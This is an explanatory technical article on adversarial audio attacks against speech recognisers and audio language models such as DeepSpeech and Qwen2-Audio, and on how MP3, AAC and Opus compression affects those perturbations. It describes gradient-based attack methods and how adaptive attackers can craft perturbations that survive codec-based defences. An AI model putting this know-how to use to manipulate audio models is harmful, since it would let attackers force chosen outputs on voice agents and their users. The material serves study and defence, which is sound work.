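# Lossy audio codecs and adversarial audio: which perturbations survive compression, and why

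## Adversarial audio and the codecs it passes through

Adversarial audio is sound that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer or one the attacker chose in advance. A person listening to it hears more or less the original recording. The model may be a speech recogniser, which turns speech into text; a speaker recogniser, which identifies a voice; or an audio language model, which takes sound as input and responds with text, speech or actions.

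Most recorded sound passes through a codec on its way to such a model. A codec encodes audio into fewer bits and decodes it again, and a lossy codec, such as MP3, AAC or Opus, does not restore the original exactly. It saves bits by rounding values to a limited set of levels (quantisation) and, in codecs like these, by using few bits for sounds that louder nearby sounds make inaudible (masking). Its bitrate is the number of bits it uses per second of audio, measured in kilobits per second (kbps), and it discards more at low bitrates. An attacker's alteration is small and meant to go unnoticed by listeners, so a codec often discards it. Some alterations survive well enough to work, depending on how the attacker made them.

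### A perturbation and its bound

Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) became the standard case. They attacked Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser. They took 100 clips of ordinary speech from a public collection and assigned ten false transcriptions to each. For every false transcription, they found an altered version of the clip that DeepSpeech transcribed as the false text, letter for letter.

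To a computer a clip is a list of numbers, here 16,000 samples per second. Write x for the original recording, the carrier, and δ for the list of changes, the perturbation. The altered clip is then

x' = x + δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i.

The bound ε prevents the attacker from simply replacing the clip with a recording of someone speaking the false text. It usually limits the largest change to any sample because this measure is easy to compute with, though it only roughly approximates what a listener notices.

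Carlini and Wagner measured the perturbation's peak relative to the carrier's and found a mean of −31 decibels, which makes it about one thirty-fifth as large. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The level was between −15 and −45 decibels in 95% of cases, and it depended on the task. Making DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech took a louder perturbation, at −20 decibels on average. Making it transcribe nothing was easier and took less than −45 decibels.

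These perturbations were also fragile. Random noise too weak to disturb the transcription of ordinary speech destroyed the attack, as did playing the clip through a loudspeaker and re-recording it. A search for the smallest δ that works tends to stop at one that only just works, so any further processing can undo it.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

The DeepSpeech attack is targeted, meaning it succeeds only if the model produces the output the attacker chose, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on transcription were mostly uninteresting, since a misspelt word does little for an attacker. They matter more when the attacker wants to make a service useless. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, tried both kinds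 on Qwen2-Audio, an open audio language model. For the targeted attack, they searched for a sound that would make the model produce a chosen sentence. For the untargeted attack, they added noise to speech to push the model's internal features as far as possible from those of the clean speech, regardless of what text the model produced.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full model, including its weights, and can calculate how each sample of the input affects the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send audio and see the responses, and must either search using many queries or compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it also works on the target. Both of these studies are white-box, as is *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026), which reports that perturbations made for one of its three models did not work on the other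 two without a fresh search. White-box results are therefore better evidence about open models, and about what is possible in principle, than about a commercial service whose weights are secret. However, an attacker who knows nothing about the service's model may still know its codec completely, because MP3, AAC and Opus are published formats with freely available software.

Most arguments about compression depend on whether the attack is adaptive. In a non-adaptive attack, the attacker computes the perturbation against the model alone, while in an adaptive attack they compute it against the model and its defence together. A small experiment by Sadasivan and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Perturbations that they had computed without allowing for shifts in time stopped working once they shifted the audio. When they included random shifts in the search, the resulting perturbations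 kept working against the same defence.

### How the search works

White-box attacks mostly find δ by projected gradient descent. The attacker first needs a loss, a number L that is small when the model's output is close to the wanted text. Because a neural network is a chain of differentiable steps, the attacker can compute the gradient of L, which gives for every sample of the input the direction and rate at which L changes when that sample changes. The attacker moves all samples a little in the direction that lowers L, then cuts back any change that has grown beyond the bound, and repeats:

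δ ← clip(δ − α∇L(x + δ), −ε, ε).

Here α is the size of the move. The clipping is the "projection": it returns δ to the set of permitted perturbations. One large move does not do the job. Carlini and Wagner found that a single step along the sign of the gradient lowered the loss quickly at first and then reached a plateau, well short of the target text, whereas many small steps, with a new gradient each time, got there. Single steps were good enough for untargeted errors. (Their own procedure was a close relative, which also penalised the size of δ and tightened the bound after each success.)

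### Measures

The success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack produces the output the attacker wanted, but studies define success differently. Carlini and Wagner required the output to match the target exactly. Roh and colleagues count a success if the target text appears word for word anywhere in the answer. For their untargeted attack, Sadasivan and colleagues used perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own output, and counted a success when it exceeded the 99th percentile for clean recordings. A success rate of this kind means little without the rate for noise alone. At the larger of their two bounds, the attack reached 63%, while random noise of similar strength reached 17%.

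Word error rate is the number of words that a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in the correct text. If the speaker says "turn the lights off now" and the transcript reads "turn the light off", one of the five words is wrong and one is missing, so the rate is 40%. Character error rate counts letters and spaces instead. The same transcript is missing five of 23 characters, a rate of 22%. Either rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors. What a rate means depends on the reference text. A high rate shows that the perturbation did damage if the reference is what the speaker said, but if the reference is the attacker's target, a low rate shows that the attack came close. Sadasivan and colleagues used the model's own transcript of the clean clip as their reference, and at the larger bound found a mean of 55% for adversarial noise and 21%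 for random noise, with very wide scatter in both.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) gives the power of the carrier relative to that of the perturbation:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(Pₓ / P_δ) decibels,

where P is the mean of the squared samples. At 20 decibels the perturbation has a hundredth of the carrier's power. At 6 decibels it has about a quarter, since 10^0.6 is roughly 4, and that is a loud perturbation. A lower SNR always means a louder one. Carlini and Wagner's −31 decibels is not an SNR with the sign reversed, because it compares peaks and not average power; a perturbation with one sharp spike and a steady hiss with the same peak would get the same figure from them and very different SNRs.

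Two further scores estimate how a listener would judge the result by comparing it with the clean original. PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality), a telephone-industry standard, predicts how listeners would rate the quality, from about 1 for bad to about 4.5 for excellent. STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) compares how the energy in each frequency band rises and falls in the two recordings, and is close to 1 when a listener could follow every word. Neither score measures whether anyone would notice the perturbation. Roh and colleagues compare attacks at an SNR of about 5.8 decibels, which gives the perturbation 26% of the carrier's power, and report a STOI of about 0.90 for speech at their main setting. Speech with that score is still intelligible, but a listener may well hear that something is wrong with the recording.

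### Where compression happens on the way to a model

Internet calls are the best documented case. WebRTC is the standard by which web browsers carry live sound and video. *WebRTC Audio Codec and Processing Requirements* (Valin and Bran, 2016) requires every WebRTC endpoint to implement Opus and G.711, and recommends offering Opus first wherever the equipment can handle audio sampled above 8 kHz. G.711, included for connecting to older telephone systems, is much simpler. It stores 8,000 samples a second in eight bits each (64 kbps) on a roughly logarithmic scale, makes no use of masking, and cannot carry anything above 4 kHz. The two ends negotiate which codec a given call uses, and may agree on a different one. *Additional WebRTC Audio Codecs for Interoperability* (Proust, 2016) covers further candidates, and the terms it defines include AMR and AMR-WB, the codecs of mobile telephony. Valin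 and Bran also recommend echo control and, for software endpoints, automatic level adjustment. These change the sound independently of the codec, so an attack that fails over a real call has not necessarily failed because of compression.

The evidence is thinner for recorded material. Roh and colleagues state that messaging applications re-encode voice notes with Opus and that streaming services transcode uploads to AAC or MP3. This is plausible, but to support it they cite only a paper on Opus and a YouTube help page on copyright matching, and they did not measure what any platform does to a file.

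The formats that the model's own interface accepts are easier to establish. For finished recordings, OpenAI's *Speech to text* guide lists MP3, M4A, OGG and WebM, along with WAV and FLAC, which can hold sound without loss. It limits each file to 25 MB and suggests a compressed format for anything larger. Uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample reaches that limit in about 13 minutes, and a 64 kbps MP3 in about 52, so a user with an hour-long meeting has good reason to compress it heavily or split it. Google's *Audio understanding* page for the Gemini models has a longer list, which includes AAC, Opus and both variants of G.711. It adds that Gemini merges all channels into one and that the audio is "Downsampled to 16 Kbps". This phrase is ambiguous, because downsampling lowers the sampling rate but kbps is a unit of bitrate. If Google means 16 kHz, the step removes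 only what lies above 8 kHz, but if it means a bitrate of 16 kbps, every input undergoes severe lossy compression.

Interfaces for live conversation generally take uncompressed samples, or PCM (pulse-code modulation). OpenAI's *Realtime* reference gives 16-bit PCM at 24 kHz as the default, with the two variants of G.711 as alternatives. Google's *Live API capabilities guide* specifies raw 16-bit PCM at 16 kHz, although its *Capabilities of the Live API*, written for Firebase users, also lists AAC, MP3 and M4A as supported types. AssemblyAI's *Audio format* page lists PCM at 24 kHz as the default for voice agents and recommends 8 kHz G.711 for telephony because it matches the phone network. Audio that reaches a model as PCM may still have been compressed earlier. When a customer calls a voice agent from a browser, the call may well travel as Opus, which the server decodes to PCM for the model,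 but the decoded samples still carry the losses from compression.

### Channel, filter and signal path

Calls and uploads use codecs to save bandwidth or storage, not for security. Any effect a codec has on a perturbation is a side effect, and it may change when a better connection allows a higher bitrate.

An operator can also compress incoming audio on purpose to try to remove perturbations before the audio reaches the model. The operator chooses the compression method and bitrate, and can compress heavily as long as the added recognition errors on ordinary recordings remain acceptable. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this idea with EnCodec, a codec whose encoder and decoder are neural networks.

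To an attacker who expects it, the same codec is a signal path to design for. The attacker searches for a perturbation that has its effect after decoding, and may discard any candidate that does not. Roh and colleagues carry this furthest, by computing the perturbation inside EnCodec's own internal representation of the sound. (Bugs in decoder software that let a malformed file corrupt a program's memory are a different problem, one of bytes and not of sound.)

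The effect of a voice agent's Opus encoder on an attack depends on who is attacking and how they prepared. Suppose a perturbation computed for the model alone stops working after compression at 64 kbps. The operator can conclude that attacks that ignore the codec will probably fail over such a call, but the test doesn't show whether an attack would fail if the attacker had downloaded the same encoder and included it in the search for a perturbation.

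## How MP3, AAC and Opus decide what to discard

MP3 and AAC are transform codecs, which convert short stretches of sound into frequency coefficients, round them and store the results. Opus does the same for music, but for most speech it instead predicts each sample from earlier ones. In every case the encoder determines what the file loses, and the decoder follows the instructions in the file.

### One frame through an MP3 encoder

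When a stereo recording with 48,000 samples a second is compressed to a 128 kbps MP3, each frame lasts 24 ms and covers 1,152 samples per channel, which the encoder processes as two blocks of 576. The bitrate allows 3,072 bits per frame for both channels together, or about 1.33 bits per sample. If the recording had 16 bits per sample, the encoder must remove eleven-twelfths of the bits. Brandenburg (1999), in *MP3 and AAC Explained*, puts MP3's "sweet spot" at this rate, with quality improving only slowly at much higher bitrates and dropping fast at much lower ones.

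The encoder begins by turning each block into frequency coefficients with the modified discrete cosine transform. For every N new samples, the transform takes 2N samples, the new ones and the N before them. It multiplies them by a window w that fades in and out, and computes N coefficients:

X_k = Σ wₙ xₙ cos[(π/N)(n + ½ + N/2)(k + ½)], summed over n = 0 to 2N − 1, for k = 0 to N − 1.

Each coefficient covers a narrow range of frequencies. Successive blocks overlap by half, and if the coefficients have not been rounded, the decoder can recover the original samples exactly by adding the overlapping parts of the inverse transforms. AAC applies this transform directly. MP3 first splits the sound into 32 bands with an older filter, then uses the transform to divide each band into 18, which gives 576 coefficients covering about 42 Hz each.

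The transform is linear, so each coefficient of an altered clip is the sum of the carrier's coefficient and the perturbation's. The encoder receives only this sum and cannot separate the two.

Alongside the transform, a perceptual model estimates how much noise the encoder can add without a listener noticing. The ear analyses sound in critical bands, ranges of frequency that are narrow at the bottom of the spectrum and wide at the top. A loud sound masks quieter ones most strongly within its own band, and less strongly in neighbouring bands and for a short time before and after. For each band of roughly this width, the model calculates a masking threshold, the level of noise it allows there. The threshold is high in a band that holds a loud vowel, so the encoder can round coarsely there, and low in a quiet band without loud neighbours.

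The masking threshold applies to the error that the encoder introduces. MP3 uses the threshold to set how coarsely it rounds, rather than to find masked sounds and delete them. Faint components disappear when they are small compared with the rounding steps.

### The quantiser

MP3 and AAC round coefficients with a power-law quantiser, which has widely spaced levels for large values and closely spaced ones for small values. For a coefficient X and a step size Δ, the encoder stores the integer

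q = sign(X) · ⌊(|X|/Δ)^(3/4) + 0.4054⌋,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and the decoder restores

X̂ = sign(q) · |q|^(4/3) · Δ.

The MPEG-1 standard prescribes the decoder's exponent of 4/3. The encoder's formula comes from the example encoder published with the standard, and other encoders may round a little differently. The constant 0.4054 puts the boundary between 0 and 1 at half a step, because (½)^(3/4) is 0.5946, which is 1 − 0.4054.

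Suppose that Δ is 10 and that two coefficients in the same band have the values 1,000 and 4. For the loud one, 100^(3/4) is 31.62, and adding the constant gives 32.03, which the encoder rounds down to 32. The decoder computes 32^(4/3) = 101.6 and returns 1,016. The error of 16 is 1.6% of the loud coefficient, but four times the size of the quiet one. For the quiet coefficient, 0.4^(3/4) is 0.503, and adding the constant gives 0.908, which the encoder rounds down to 0, so the decoder returns 0. If Δ were 5, the sum would be 1.25, the encoder would store 1, and the decoder would return 5, which is 25% too large.

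The levels nearest to the loud coefficient are 974 and 1,016, which are 42 apart, while the levels near zero are 0, 10 and 25. Loud components therefore carry most of the absolute rounding error before the encoder applies its perceptual model. Brandenburg describes this as noise shaping already built into the quantiser.

### Fitting the frame into its bits

The encoder still has to choose Δ. A global gain sets the step size for the whole block, and a scalefactor for each band makes the steps in that band finer where necessary. Encoders usually find these settings by trial and error, in two nested loops.

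The inner loop controls the number of bits. It rounds the coefficients with the current settings and counts the bits needed to store them in a Huffman code, which assigns short codewords to common values, mostly small ones. Huffman coding is itself lossless, as MPEG, the standards group behind both formats, notes in its description of MPEG-1 audio. If the count is over budget, the encoder enlarges the step for the whole block and tries again. Larger steps produce smaller integers and more zeros, which take fewer bits to store.

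The outer loop controls the noise. It compares the rounding error in each band with the masking threshold, and where the error exceeds the threshold, it changes that band's scalefactor to make the rounding finer. Finer rounding uses more bits, so the encoder must run the inner loop again. The outer loop stops when the error is below the threshold in every band.

At low bitrates, the encoder may never meet both the bit budget and the masking threshold. The inner loop can always meet the budget, if necessary by making the quantization step so large that every coefficient becomes zero. But the outer loop may keep making steps finer to reduce the error, and the inner loop then has to coarsen them again. Encoders have rules for stopping early, and their developers tune the perceptual model for each bitrate so that it allows more error when fewer bits are available. The threshold at a low bitrate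 therefore depends partly on the bit budget, and some of the error that the encoder accepts is audible.

An encoder that runs short of bits sets some coefficients to zero, most often those at high frequencies. If it decides this separately for each block, the highest frequency it keeps varies over time, which listeners find worse than a steady limit. Brandenburg therefore recommends a fixed cutoff when the bitrate cannot support the full range, and calls 16 kHz or lower a good choice. The filters make this cutoff very steep, so they remove components above it however loud they are.

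This section describes a typical encoder, because the MPEG standards prescribe only the file format and the decoder. Brandenburg points out that an encoder could omit the perceptual model, ignore the scalefactors, run a simple inner loop and still produce valid files, some of which would sound good. Actual products differ in their perceptual models, search strategies, cutoffs and rules for changing the block length. Two MP3 encoders running at 64 kbps can therefore zero different coefficients of the same clip, so an experiment with one encoder is direct evidence only about that encoder at the settings tested. Decoders matter much less, since those that comply with the standard have no audible differences.

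### What AAC does differently

AAC keeps MP3's power-law quantiser, Huffman coding and nested loops. Its main change is a longer transform, with up to 1,024 coefficients per block compared with MP3's 576. With 1,024 coefficients at 48,000 samples a second, each covers about 23 Hz. This finer frequency resolution lets the encoder describe a steady tone with fewer significant coefficients.

Longer blocks make it harder to preserve timing. When the decoder turns a coefficient back into sound, its rounding error spreads over the whole window, which for a long AAC block is 2,048 samples, or about 43 ms. If a consonant begins abruptly near the end of the window, part of the error comes before it as a pre-echo, in what should be silence. MP3 and AAC can both switch to shorter blocks around such events. Brandenburg gives a response time of 5.3 ms for AAC's short blocks, against 18.6 ms for MP3.

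Temporal noise shaping addresses the same problem inside a block. The encoder predicts each coefficient from its neighbours along the frequency axis and quantises the difference between the predicted and actual values. The decoder reverses the prediction, which makes the rounding error rise and fall with the loudness of the signal during the block. This is particularly useful for speech at low bitrates, because a voice produces a pulse of sound every few milliseconds and a long block contains several of them. Without temporal noise shaping, the error fills the gaps between pulses and can make one speaker sound like two overlaid recordings of the same person.

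Noise substitution, introduced in the MPEG-4 version of AAC, discards far more. A listener cannot tell one stretch of hiss from another with the same loudness and spectrum. If a band contains only noise-like sound, such as part of an "s" or wind, the encoder can store the total energy of its coefficients instead of the coefficients themselves. The decoder then generates random coefficients with that energy. The band's original detail is lost, including any perturbation, except for the perturbation's contribution to the total energy.

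Of these tools, only noise substitution replaces part of the signal with synthetic noise. Temporal noise shaping still transmits the coefficients and changes only where the error falls. Ordinary quantisation leaves silence where it rounds a coefficient to zero. Intensity stereo, which MP3 also has, sends one combined signal for both channels and discards detail in their difference. Noise substitution is optional in AAC, so the file format alone does not show whether the encoder used it.

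Brandenburg estimates that AAC, with all its improvements, matches the quality of MP3 at about 70% of the bitrate on average. The two formats therefore differ in quality when compared at the same bitrate. For stereo at 48,000 samples a second, AAC gives its best balance of quality and bitrate at about 96 kbps.

### Opus for speech: the SILK layer

Opus, specified in the Internet standard *Definition of the Opus Audio Codec* (Valin, Vos and Terriberry, 2012), combines two codecs that began separately. SILK, which came from Skype, uses linear prediction, and CELT uses the modified discrete cosine transform. Linear prediction codes the lower frequencies of speech more efficiently, while a transform is better for music and for the higher frequencies of speech.

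SILK treats a voice as a source of sound followed by a filter. In simplified form, the decoder builds each sample s from a scaled input e, called the excitation, and a weighted sum of the preceding samples:

sᵢ = g·eᵢ + Σ aⱼ sᵢ₋ⱼ, summed over j = 1 to p.

The weights aⱼ describe the resonances of the vocal tract, which distinguish one vowel from another, and g is a gain. There are 16 weights when the sound extends to 8 kHz. For voiced sounds such as vowels, another filter predicts the excitation from its values one pitch period earlier. The encoder sends the weights, the gains, the pitch and a rounded version of the excitation that was not predicted. A typical 20 ms frame has four 5 ms subframes, each with its own gain.

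This takes few bits because a few dozen numbers describe the resonances and the pitch, and the remaining excitation is small. Sound unlike a voice is harder to predict, so more of it ends up in the excitation, which the codec rounds. A perturbation unrelated to the speaker's pitch or resonances would mostly end up there.

### Opus for music: the CELT layer

CELT divides the coefficients of each block into 21 bands that roughly follow the ear's critical bands. In a 20 ms frame, the lowest band runs from 0 to 200 Hz and has eight coefficients, and the highest runs from 15.6 to 20 kHz and has 176. The encoder stores each band's energy separately from its shape, which is the pattern of relative sizes and signs among the coefficients. It first rounds the energy to steps of 6 decibels, then uses more bits to refine it.

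The encoder describes the shape by placing positive or negative unit pulses on the coefficients. With eight coefficients, one pulse allows 16 patterns, which take 4 bits to encode, and two pulses allow 128 patterns, which take 7 bits. The decoder scales the chosen pattern to the stored energy, so a single pulse puts all the band's energy into one coefficient.

When bits run out, CELT keeps nearly the right energy in each band but codes the band's internal pattern crudely or not at all, whereas MP3 silences any band whose coefficients all round to zero. Valin and colleagues consider it important to preserve each band's energy, however coarsely the encoder codes the pattern, because the ear is sensitive to that energy.

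The encoder and decoder both derive the division of bits among the bands from the size of the frame and a fixed table, rather than from a new masking calculation for every frame. At the table's lowest setting above zero, coefficients below 200 Hz get about 2.8 bits each, those between 3.2 and 4 kHz get 0.3, and those above 4 kHz get none. At the middle setting, the lowest band gets 4.2 bits per coefficient, the band just below 8 kHz gets 0.9, and the highest gets about 0.03. The encoder can shift this balance towards higher or lower frequencies, or give extra bits to particular bands. A fixed table works reasonably well because giving a band's shape the same number of bits in each frame keeps the band's coding noise at a roughly constant distance below the signal. The noise then has the same broad spectrum as the signal, which is similar to that of the masking threshold.

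The encoder can also spend no bits on the shape of a high-frequency band, because a few isolated pulses would sound worse. The decoder then makes up a shape, normally by copying the pattern from lower frequencies, and scales it to the stored energy. In blocks with sudden onsets, it can also insert pseudo-random noise where a band would otherwise drop out. Like AAC's noise substitution, these methods keep the energy approximately right but lose the original detail.

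### Hybrid frames and audio bandwidth

Opus has a hybrid mode for speech with content above 8 kHz at medium bitrates. SILK codes everything up to 8 kHz, CELT codes everything above it, and the decoder adds their outputs. The two ranges don't overlap because CELT discards its first 17 bands in this mode.

Opus offers five audio bandwidths, each defined by the highest frequency it retains. The standard recommends bitrates for three of them, assuming 20 ms frames. *RTP Payload Format for the Opus Speech and Audio Codec* (Spittka, Vos and Valin, 2015), which specifies how to send Opus over a network, repeats the same figures.

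| Audio bandwidth | Highest frequency | Effective sampling rate | Recommended for speech | Recommended for music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband | 4 kHz | 8 kHz | 8–12 kbps | none given |
| Medium-band | 6 kHz | 12 kHz | none given | none given |
| Wideband | 8 kHz | 16 kHz | 16–20 kbps | none given |
| Super-wideband | 12 kHz | 24 kHz | none given | none given |
| Fullband | 20 kHz | 48 kHz | 28–40 kbps | 48–64 kbps mono, 64–128 kbps stereo |

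Opus accepts any bitrate from 6 to 510 kbps. Unless an application sets the audio bandwidth, the reference encoder chooses it based on the current bitrate and can change it during a call. A drop in network capacity may therefore remove the top half of a voice's spectrum as well as make the rounding coarser.

At a low bitrate, an encoder can also reduce a stereo recording to one channel. According to *Opus Recommended Settings*, a guide on the Xiph.Org Foundation's wiki, the Opus encoder tends to start mixing stereo down to mono at about 19 kbps. Anything that has opposite signs in the two channels cancels out in the mix.

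### Constant and variable bitrate

At a constant bitrate, every frame gets the same number of bits, so the rounding is finer in passages that are easy to code and coarser in hard ones. At a variable bitrate, the encoder gives fewer bits to easy frames and more to hard ones, which keeps the quality steadier. Spittka and colleagues say that variable bitrate can achieve higher quality at the same average bitrate, and consider it the best choice for most voice transmission.

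Even at a "constant" bitrate, MP3 and AAC can use more bits for some frames than for others, because both have a bit reservoir that lets an easy frame leave unused bits for a harder one that follows. Valin and colleagues describe this mode as equivalent to the *constrained* variable bitrate of Opus. Opus uses variable bitrate by default. It also has a truly constant mode for networks that require fixed-size packets and for some encrypted calls, where changes in packet size could reveal something about the speech.

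Opus's SILK layer naturally produces frames of varying size, whereas its CELT layer can fill any given number of bits exactly. In a hybrid frame at constant bitrate, CELT gets the bits that SILK leaves unused, so the quality above 8 kHz depends partly on how hard the sound below 8 kHz was to code.

The choice between constant and variable bitrate affects where in a recording a perturbation is most likely to survive. Under a constant bitrate, a pause between words may get enough bits to preserve faint background detail. Under a variable bitrate, the same pause is likely to get fewer. Opus can reduce the data further with discontinuous transmission, which sends only one frame every 400 ms during silence or background noise. The decoder fills the gaps with comfort noise that it generates itself, so detail in the skipped frames is lost. Spittka and colleagues recommend continuous transmission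 unless network capacity is severely limited, so an operator cannot assume that a call uses discontinuous transmission.

### The same bitrate for speech and for music

The bitrate limits how much data an encoder can store, but how much it needs depends on the material. For example, 32 kbps is within the Opus standard's recommended range for fullband speech, but is between half and two-thirds of the rate it recommends for mono music.

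Opus also uses its bits differently for speech and music. A held vowel has a regular pitch and a few broad resonances, which SILK can describe compactly. A chord on several instruments has many separate tones with no common pitch, which SILK's filters predict poorly, so Opus should use CELT for it. SILK's losses are mainly errors in the unpredicted excitation, while CELT's are mainly crude shapes in the higher bands. Moving a perturbation from a speech carrier to a musical one may therefore change which coding method Opus applies to it, even if the user-visible settings stay the same.

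MP3 and AAC use the same coding method for speech and music, but the results depend on the content. Dense music raises the masking threshold across much of the spectrum, which permits large quantization steps in many bands. It also needs many non-zero coefficients, and at low bitrates the encoder discards those at the highest frequencies. Speech has gaps between words and often little energy at high frequencies, so it provides less masking in those gaps and frequencies. Speech is difficult to code because it changes faster than a long block can follow.

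An MP3's bitrate is the total for all its channels, so a mono recording at 64 kbps has as many bits per sample as a stereo recording at 128 kbps with the same sampling rate.

### Models that receive nothing above 8 kHz

Digital audio can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. Many speech models, including Qwen2-Audio and Whisper, OpenAI's openly available speech recogniser, convert all their input to 16,000 samples a second, so nothing above 8 kHz reaches them. An MP3 encoder's 16 kHz cutoff therefore has no direct effect on these models and gives an operator no protection beyond that of the resampling. A narrowband Opus call does affect them, because it removes everything between 4 and 8 kHz, half the frequency range they can use.

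In Opus's hybrid mode, CELT codes only the audio above 8 kHz. Resampling removes that part before it reaches the model, so the model receives only audio coded by SILK. SILK may therefore alter a perturbation in much the same way in a fullband speech call as in a wideband one.

The sampling rate also affects how heavily a given bitrate compresses audio. For mono audio at 16,000 samples a second, MP3's sweet spot of 1.33 bits per sample is only about 21 kbps, and 64 kbps provides three times as many bits per sample. For Opus, 64 kbps is well above the 28–40 kbps that the standard recommends even for fullband speech. A perturbation in a mono speech clip that survives either codec at 64 kbps has therefore survived only mild compression, and may still fail at the bitrates common in voice calls.

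## What quantisation does to a small perturbation

An attacker's perturbation usually changes each coefficient by less than one quantisation step, but some of it can survive rounding. The encoder rounds the perturbation together with the carrier, so the result depends on where the carrier's value lies between two levels.

The derivation below applies the theory of dither, which audio engineers use in digital recording, to an attacker's perturbation. It does not come from a published source. The nearest precedent is *Quantization effects on digital watermarks* (Eggers and Girod, 2001), which uses dither theory to study whether a detector can still find a watermark, a faint pattern that identifies a file's owner, after quantisation. That detector only measures the correlation between the file and the pattern, so its response is easier to predict than a neural network's.

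### One coefficient

Take a quantiser with levels Δ apart and boundaries halfway between them. It turns a carrier coefficient x into Q(x), the nearest multiple of Δ. The attacker adds a positive amount δ, smaller than Δ, which changes the decoded value by

D = Q(x + δ) − Q(x).

D equals Δ if a boundary lies between x and x + δ, and 0 if not.

Suppose the step size Δ is 1 and the perturbation δ is 0.1. If x is 0.05, both x and x + δ lie in the dead zone, the range from −0.5 to 0.5 that the quantiser rounds to zero, so the decoder returns 0 with or without the perturbation. If x is 7.45, the perturbation takes it over the boundary at 7.5, and the output changes from 7 to 8, which is ten times the change the attacker made.

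Now suppose that x is equally likely to lie anywhere between two boundaries. The chance that it lies close enough to the upper one for δ to take it across is δ/Δ, so the mean and variance of the change are

E[D] = Δ · (δ/Δ) = δ,

Var[D] = δ(Δ − δ).

If a perturbation is one-tenth of the quantisation step, and the original value is equally likely to fall anywhere within a step, the perturbation leaves the output unchanged nine times out of ten. In the remaining case it moves the output by a full step, which is ten times its original size. The average change in the output therefore equals the perturbation that the attacker added.

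The levels of an MP3 or AAC quantiser are not evenly spaced, but the same reasoning holds locally. With a step size of 10, the levels nearest to 1,000 are 974 and 1,016. Adding 4 to a coefficient of 1,000 leaves the output at 1,016, while adding 4 to a coefficient of 996 moves the output from 974 to 1,016. Among coefficients of about this size, a change of 4 crosses a boundary roughly one time in ten, and the output then jumps by 42.

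### The carrier as dither

Dither is random noise that an engineer adds to a signal before rounding it. Lipshitz, Wannamaker and Vanderkooy (1992), in *Quantization and Dither*, explain why this helps. Without dither, the rounding error is a fixed function of the signal, and if the signal is only a few steps high, listeners hear the error as distortion. When they simulated the rounding of a 1 kHz tone four steps high from trough to peak, the output contained sharp spurious tones at multiples of 1 kHz. Adding dither v that is equally likely to take any value across exactly one step makes the average error zero for every input:

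E[Q(x + v)] = x.

This kind of dither lets even a signal much smaller than a quantisation step come through on average, with added noise, but only if the dither's width is a whole number of steps. The variance of the error still depends on the input, so listeners can hear the noise rise and fall with the signal.

In an adversarial clip, the perturbation is the small signal and the carrier acts as the dither. If the carrier's coefficients are spread evenly over whole quantisation steps, the average output follows the perturbation exactly. Real carriers aren't designed as dither, so their coefficients may not be spread evenly enough.

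Widrow (1956), in *Rough Amplitude Quantization by Nyquist Sampling*, described the quantiser as having an "average gain" of one. His quantising theorem gives a condition under which the statistics of a signal can be recovered after rounding. The condition concerns the characteristic function, which is the Fourier transform of the signal's probability density:

φ(u) = E[e^(iux)].

In the version in *Statistical Theory of Quantization* (Widrow, Kollár and Liu, 1996), the whole distribution of x can be reconstructed from the rounded values if φ(u) is zero whenever |u| exceeds π/Δ. For the average alone, φ(u) need only be zero from slightly below 2π/Δ upwards. Adding a constant δ to x multiplies φ(u) by e^(iuδ), which has size one and so leaves the zeros where they were. If x meets the condition, x + δ does too, so the average of the rounded values rises by exactly δ.

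Roughly, the condition requires the distribution to be smooth on the scale of one step. Widrow and colleagues illustrate it with the ages of the US population in 1992. They grouped the ages into ten-year bins, which discarded each person's exact age, but interpolating between the bins gave a curve close to the original one-year figures.

No real signal meets the condition exactly. Widrow and colleagues give a rule of thumb for Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, which meet it to a good approximation when the standard deviation is at least one step. Most other distributions need finer steps. For a very small perturbation, the share that gets through on average depends only on the carrier's probability density f at the boundaries:

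share = Δ · Σ f((k + ½)Δ), summed over all whole numbers k.

The table applies this formula to a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution, both with a mean of zero. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails.

| Standard deviation of the carrier's coefficients | Share passed, Gaussian | Share passed, Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 100% | 98% |
| 1 step | 100% | 92% |
| ½ step | 99% | 73% |
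| ¼ step | 43% | 34% |
| ⅛ step | 0.2% | 4% |

A small perturbation can therefore survive even when the carrier's coefficient lies in the dead zone. A coefficient of 0.45 is inside the zone but crosses a boundary as easily as one of 7.45. The perturbation vanishes when nearly all the carrier's coefficients lie near the middle of the dead zone, which happens in bands where the encoder uses a step several times larger than the typical coefficient. At low bitrates, these are mostly the high-frequency bands.

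Lipshitz and colleagues note that many analogue signals already contain enough noise to act as dither when a converter digitises them. Background noise in a recording could likewise help a perturbation survive a codec, but only in bands where the noise is not much smaller than the codec's step, which is usually far larger than a converter's.

### Ten thousand coefficients

A perturbation changes thousands of coefficients at once. Suppose Δ is still 1 and δ is still 0.1, and the attacker changes 10,000 coefficients, each of which pushes the model equally towards the attacker's output. The transform produces one coefficient per new sample, so 10,000 coefficients cover about 0.6 seconds of sound at 16,000 samples a second. Before compression, the changes add up to 1,000.

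If the carrier is spread evenly over the quantisation steps, about 1,000 of the 10,000 coefficients change by a full step and the rest do not change. The summed shift still averages 1,000 steps. Its variance is 10,000 × 0.09 = 900, so its standard deviation is 30 and the sum lies between 940 and 1,060 about 95% of the time. The codec therefore removes the perturbation from about 90% of the coefficients but leaves its total effect almost unchanged.

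A perturbation δ smaller than the quantisation step Δ can survive in the sum of many coefficients. Over n coefficients, the total shift has a mean of nδ and a standard deviation of √(nδ(Δ − δ)), so the mean grows in proportion to n and the scatter only with its square root. If δ = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the total shift over 100 coefficients averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3, whereas the shift in a single coefficient is usually zero.

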